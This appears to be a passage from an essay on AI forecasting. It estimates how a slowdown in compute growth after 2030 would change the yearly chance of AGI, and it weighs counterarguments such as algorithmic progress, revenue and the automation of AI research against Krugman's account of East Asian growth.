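| Fast to 2028, then the old rate | 14.5 | 3.5% |
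| Old rate from 2027 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Old rate since 1956, no surge | 10 | 2.6% |

If growth reverts after 2030, about 3.1 percentage points of the 4.5% come from the four years of fast growth, and the later slowdown doesn't affect them. It does lower the chance of AGI in each year after 2030, from almost 0.8% to 0.24%. That is slightly below the 0.27% in a world that never had a surge, because by then the surge would have added 45 failed trials. For the same reason, a surge that ended today would leave the estimate slightly below the no-surge figure.

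This small penalty depends on the formula, which treats every order of magnitude as equally promising. Davidson's even spread over 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP gives the opposite result. If fast growth lasts to the end of 2030, training runs will reach about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the chance of AGI after that will be about 1.3% a year even at the old growth rate. Without the surge, compute would still be near 10¹⁹ FLOP, below Davidson's range, and the chance would be zero.

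The formula also leaves out the lasting benefit of having reached a given level of compute. After a slowdown, researchers would still have the chips and could train at 2030's scale every year. A method invented in 2034 could use all that compute immediately, just as the reasoning methods that solved ARC-AGI-1 used years of earlier scaling. By the end of 2030, the largest training runs would be about 11 OOM ahead of the old trend, equal to more than 50 years of growth at the old rate.

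### AGI soon or much later

The argument that AGI will come either soon or much later rests on the same drop in the annual chance of its arrival. AGI is most likely to arrive while compute and research effort are growing fastest, and neither can grow at its present rate much beyond 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, the wait could be long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, summarized the argument as "this decade or bust" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, made a similar case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

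Todd puts the decisive period at about 2028 to 2032. He estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. He gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these odds can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

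His own estimates show a smaller drop than the slogan suggests. If fast growth ends in 2029, they imply a chance of AGI of about 16% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. The chance falls only gradually because AI might already be close to AGI when growth slows. The slowdown would cause a long wait only if AGI still needed much more compute. One more order of magnitude would take five years at the old, slower rate instead of a year and a half, and five more would take 25 years instead of eight.

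The argument also does not by itself make AGI likely soon. In the illustration, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is only 3.1%, even though the annual chance falls by more than two-thirds after that. Slower input growth explains why the annual chance should fall. Todd starts from a much higher annual chance because of his view of how capable current systems already are.

**Algorithms may keep improving.** *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if AI's share of the economy stopped growing, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year, and better hardware would multiply it by another 1.4. Together they would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years.

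If algorithms improve at that rate regardless of compute, a slowdown matters much less. With trials counted in effective compute, a return to the old rate after 2030 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments and some of the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it slows in proportion to compute, which would make the post's estimate of steady threefold gains too high.

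**Revenue may pay for further growth in spending.** Frontier AI companies earn around $100 billion a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Their revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Training costs have grown more slowly, so developers could keep raising their training budgets without spending a larger share of revenue on them.

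Revenue growth is also limited, however. At 5.5-fold growth a year, revenue would reach $10 trillion in less than three years and exceed today's world output about 16 months later. Todd thinks systems earning $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI. Revenue can therefore pay for fast growth in compute well into the 2030s mainly if AI is already doing much of the economy's work. If AI stays a useful tool, revenue levels off and so do training budgets. This supports the argument, since the advances that would bring AGI soon would also generate the revenue to pay for the compute.

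**AI may automate AI research.** METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again. Frontier models have now passed 16 hours at 50% reliability, and METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

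One version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues includes research labour. In that version, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the total labour going into research would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace, compared with the 1.6-fold growth of OpenAI's staff. Since people cannot be hired that fast, AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about four every year.

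Anthropic's employees have reported gains of that order in surveys. According to 80,000 Hours, their estimates of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. But coding is only part of research, and METR measured a much smaller overall gain. AI assistance is still the best reason to doubt that progress must slow around 2030, because it is the one input that could grow faster as AI improves. If it does, AGI will probably arrive soon, which again fits the argument. AI assistance would count against the argument only if it kept progress fast for decades without leading to AGI.

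### Krugman's comparison

Economists have seen rapid growth end for similar reasons. In "The Myth of Asia's Miracle" (1994), Paul Krugman argued that East Asia's fast-growing economies had mostly added more workers, schooling and capital, and had barely become more efficient at using them. Between 1966 and 1990, the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. Neither increase could be repeated, because both shares have an upper limit. Krugman compared these economies to the Soviet Union, whose rapid growth had also relied on such one-off increases and had faded.

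The AI surge includes several increases of this kind, each with a maximum: AI has taken a growing share of advanced chip production, training has lengthened towards a full year, and reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny part of training compute to most of it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI's compute trend. *On AI and Compute* summarises his view that if huge increases in compute produced recent progress, people should expect less from each further increase, and the current pace cannot last.

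Krugman divided economic growth into added inputs and greater efficiency, and growth in effective compute can be divided the same way. Since 2018, higher spending has contributed about 0.48 OOM a year and cheaper computation 0.14. Better algorithms have contributed another 0.48 if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Spending therefore accounts for about 44% of the total, whereas Krugman attributed Singapore's growth almost entirely to inputs. Growth in effective compute would slow when spending levelled off, but it should not come close to stopping unless algorithmic progress depends heavily on growing compute.

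The comparison also fails because AI systems that can do research add to the workforce that improves them, while Singapore could not manufacture more workers. And Krugman was asking how fast an economy could keep growing, whereas developers need to reach AGI only once. When Singapore's employment rate stopped rising, the country kept the income it had already gained. If the compute available in 2030 is enough for AGI, developers do not need another decade of rapid growth to build it.
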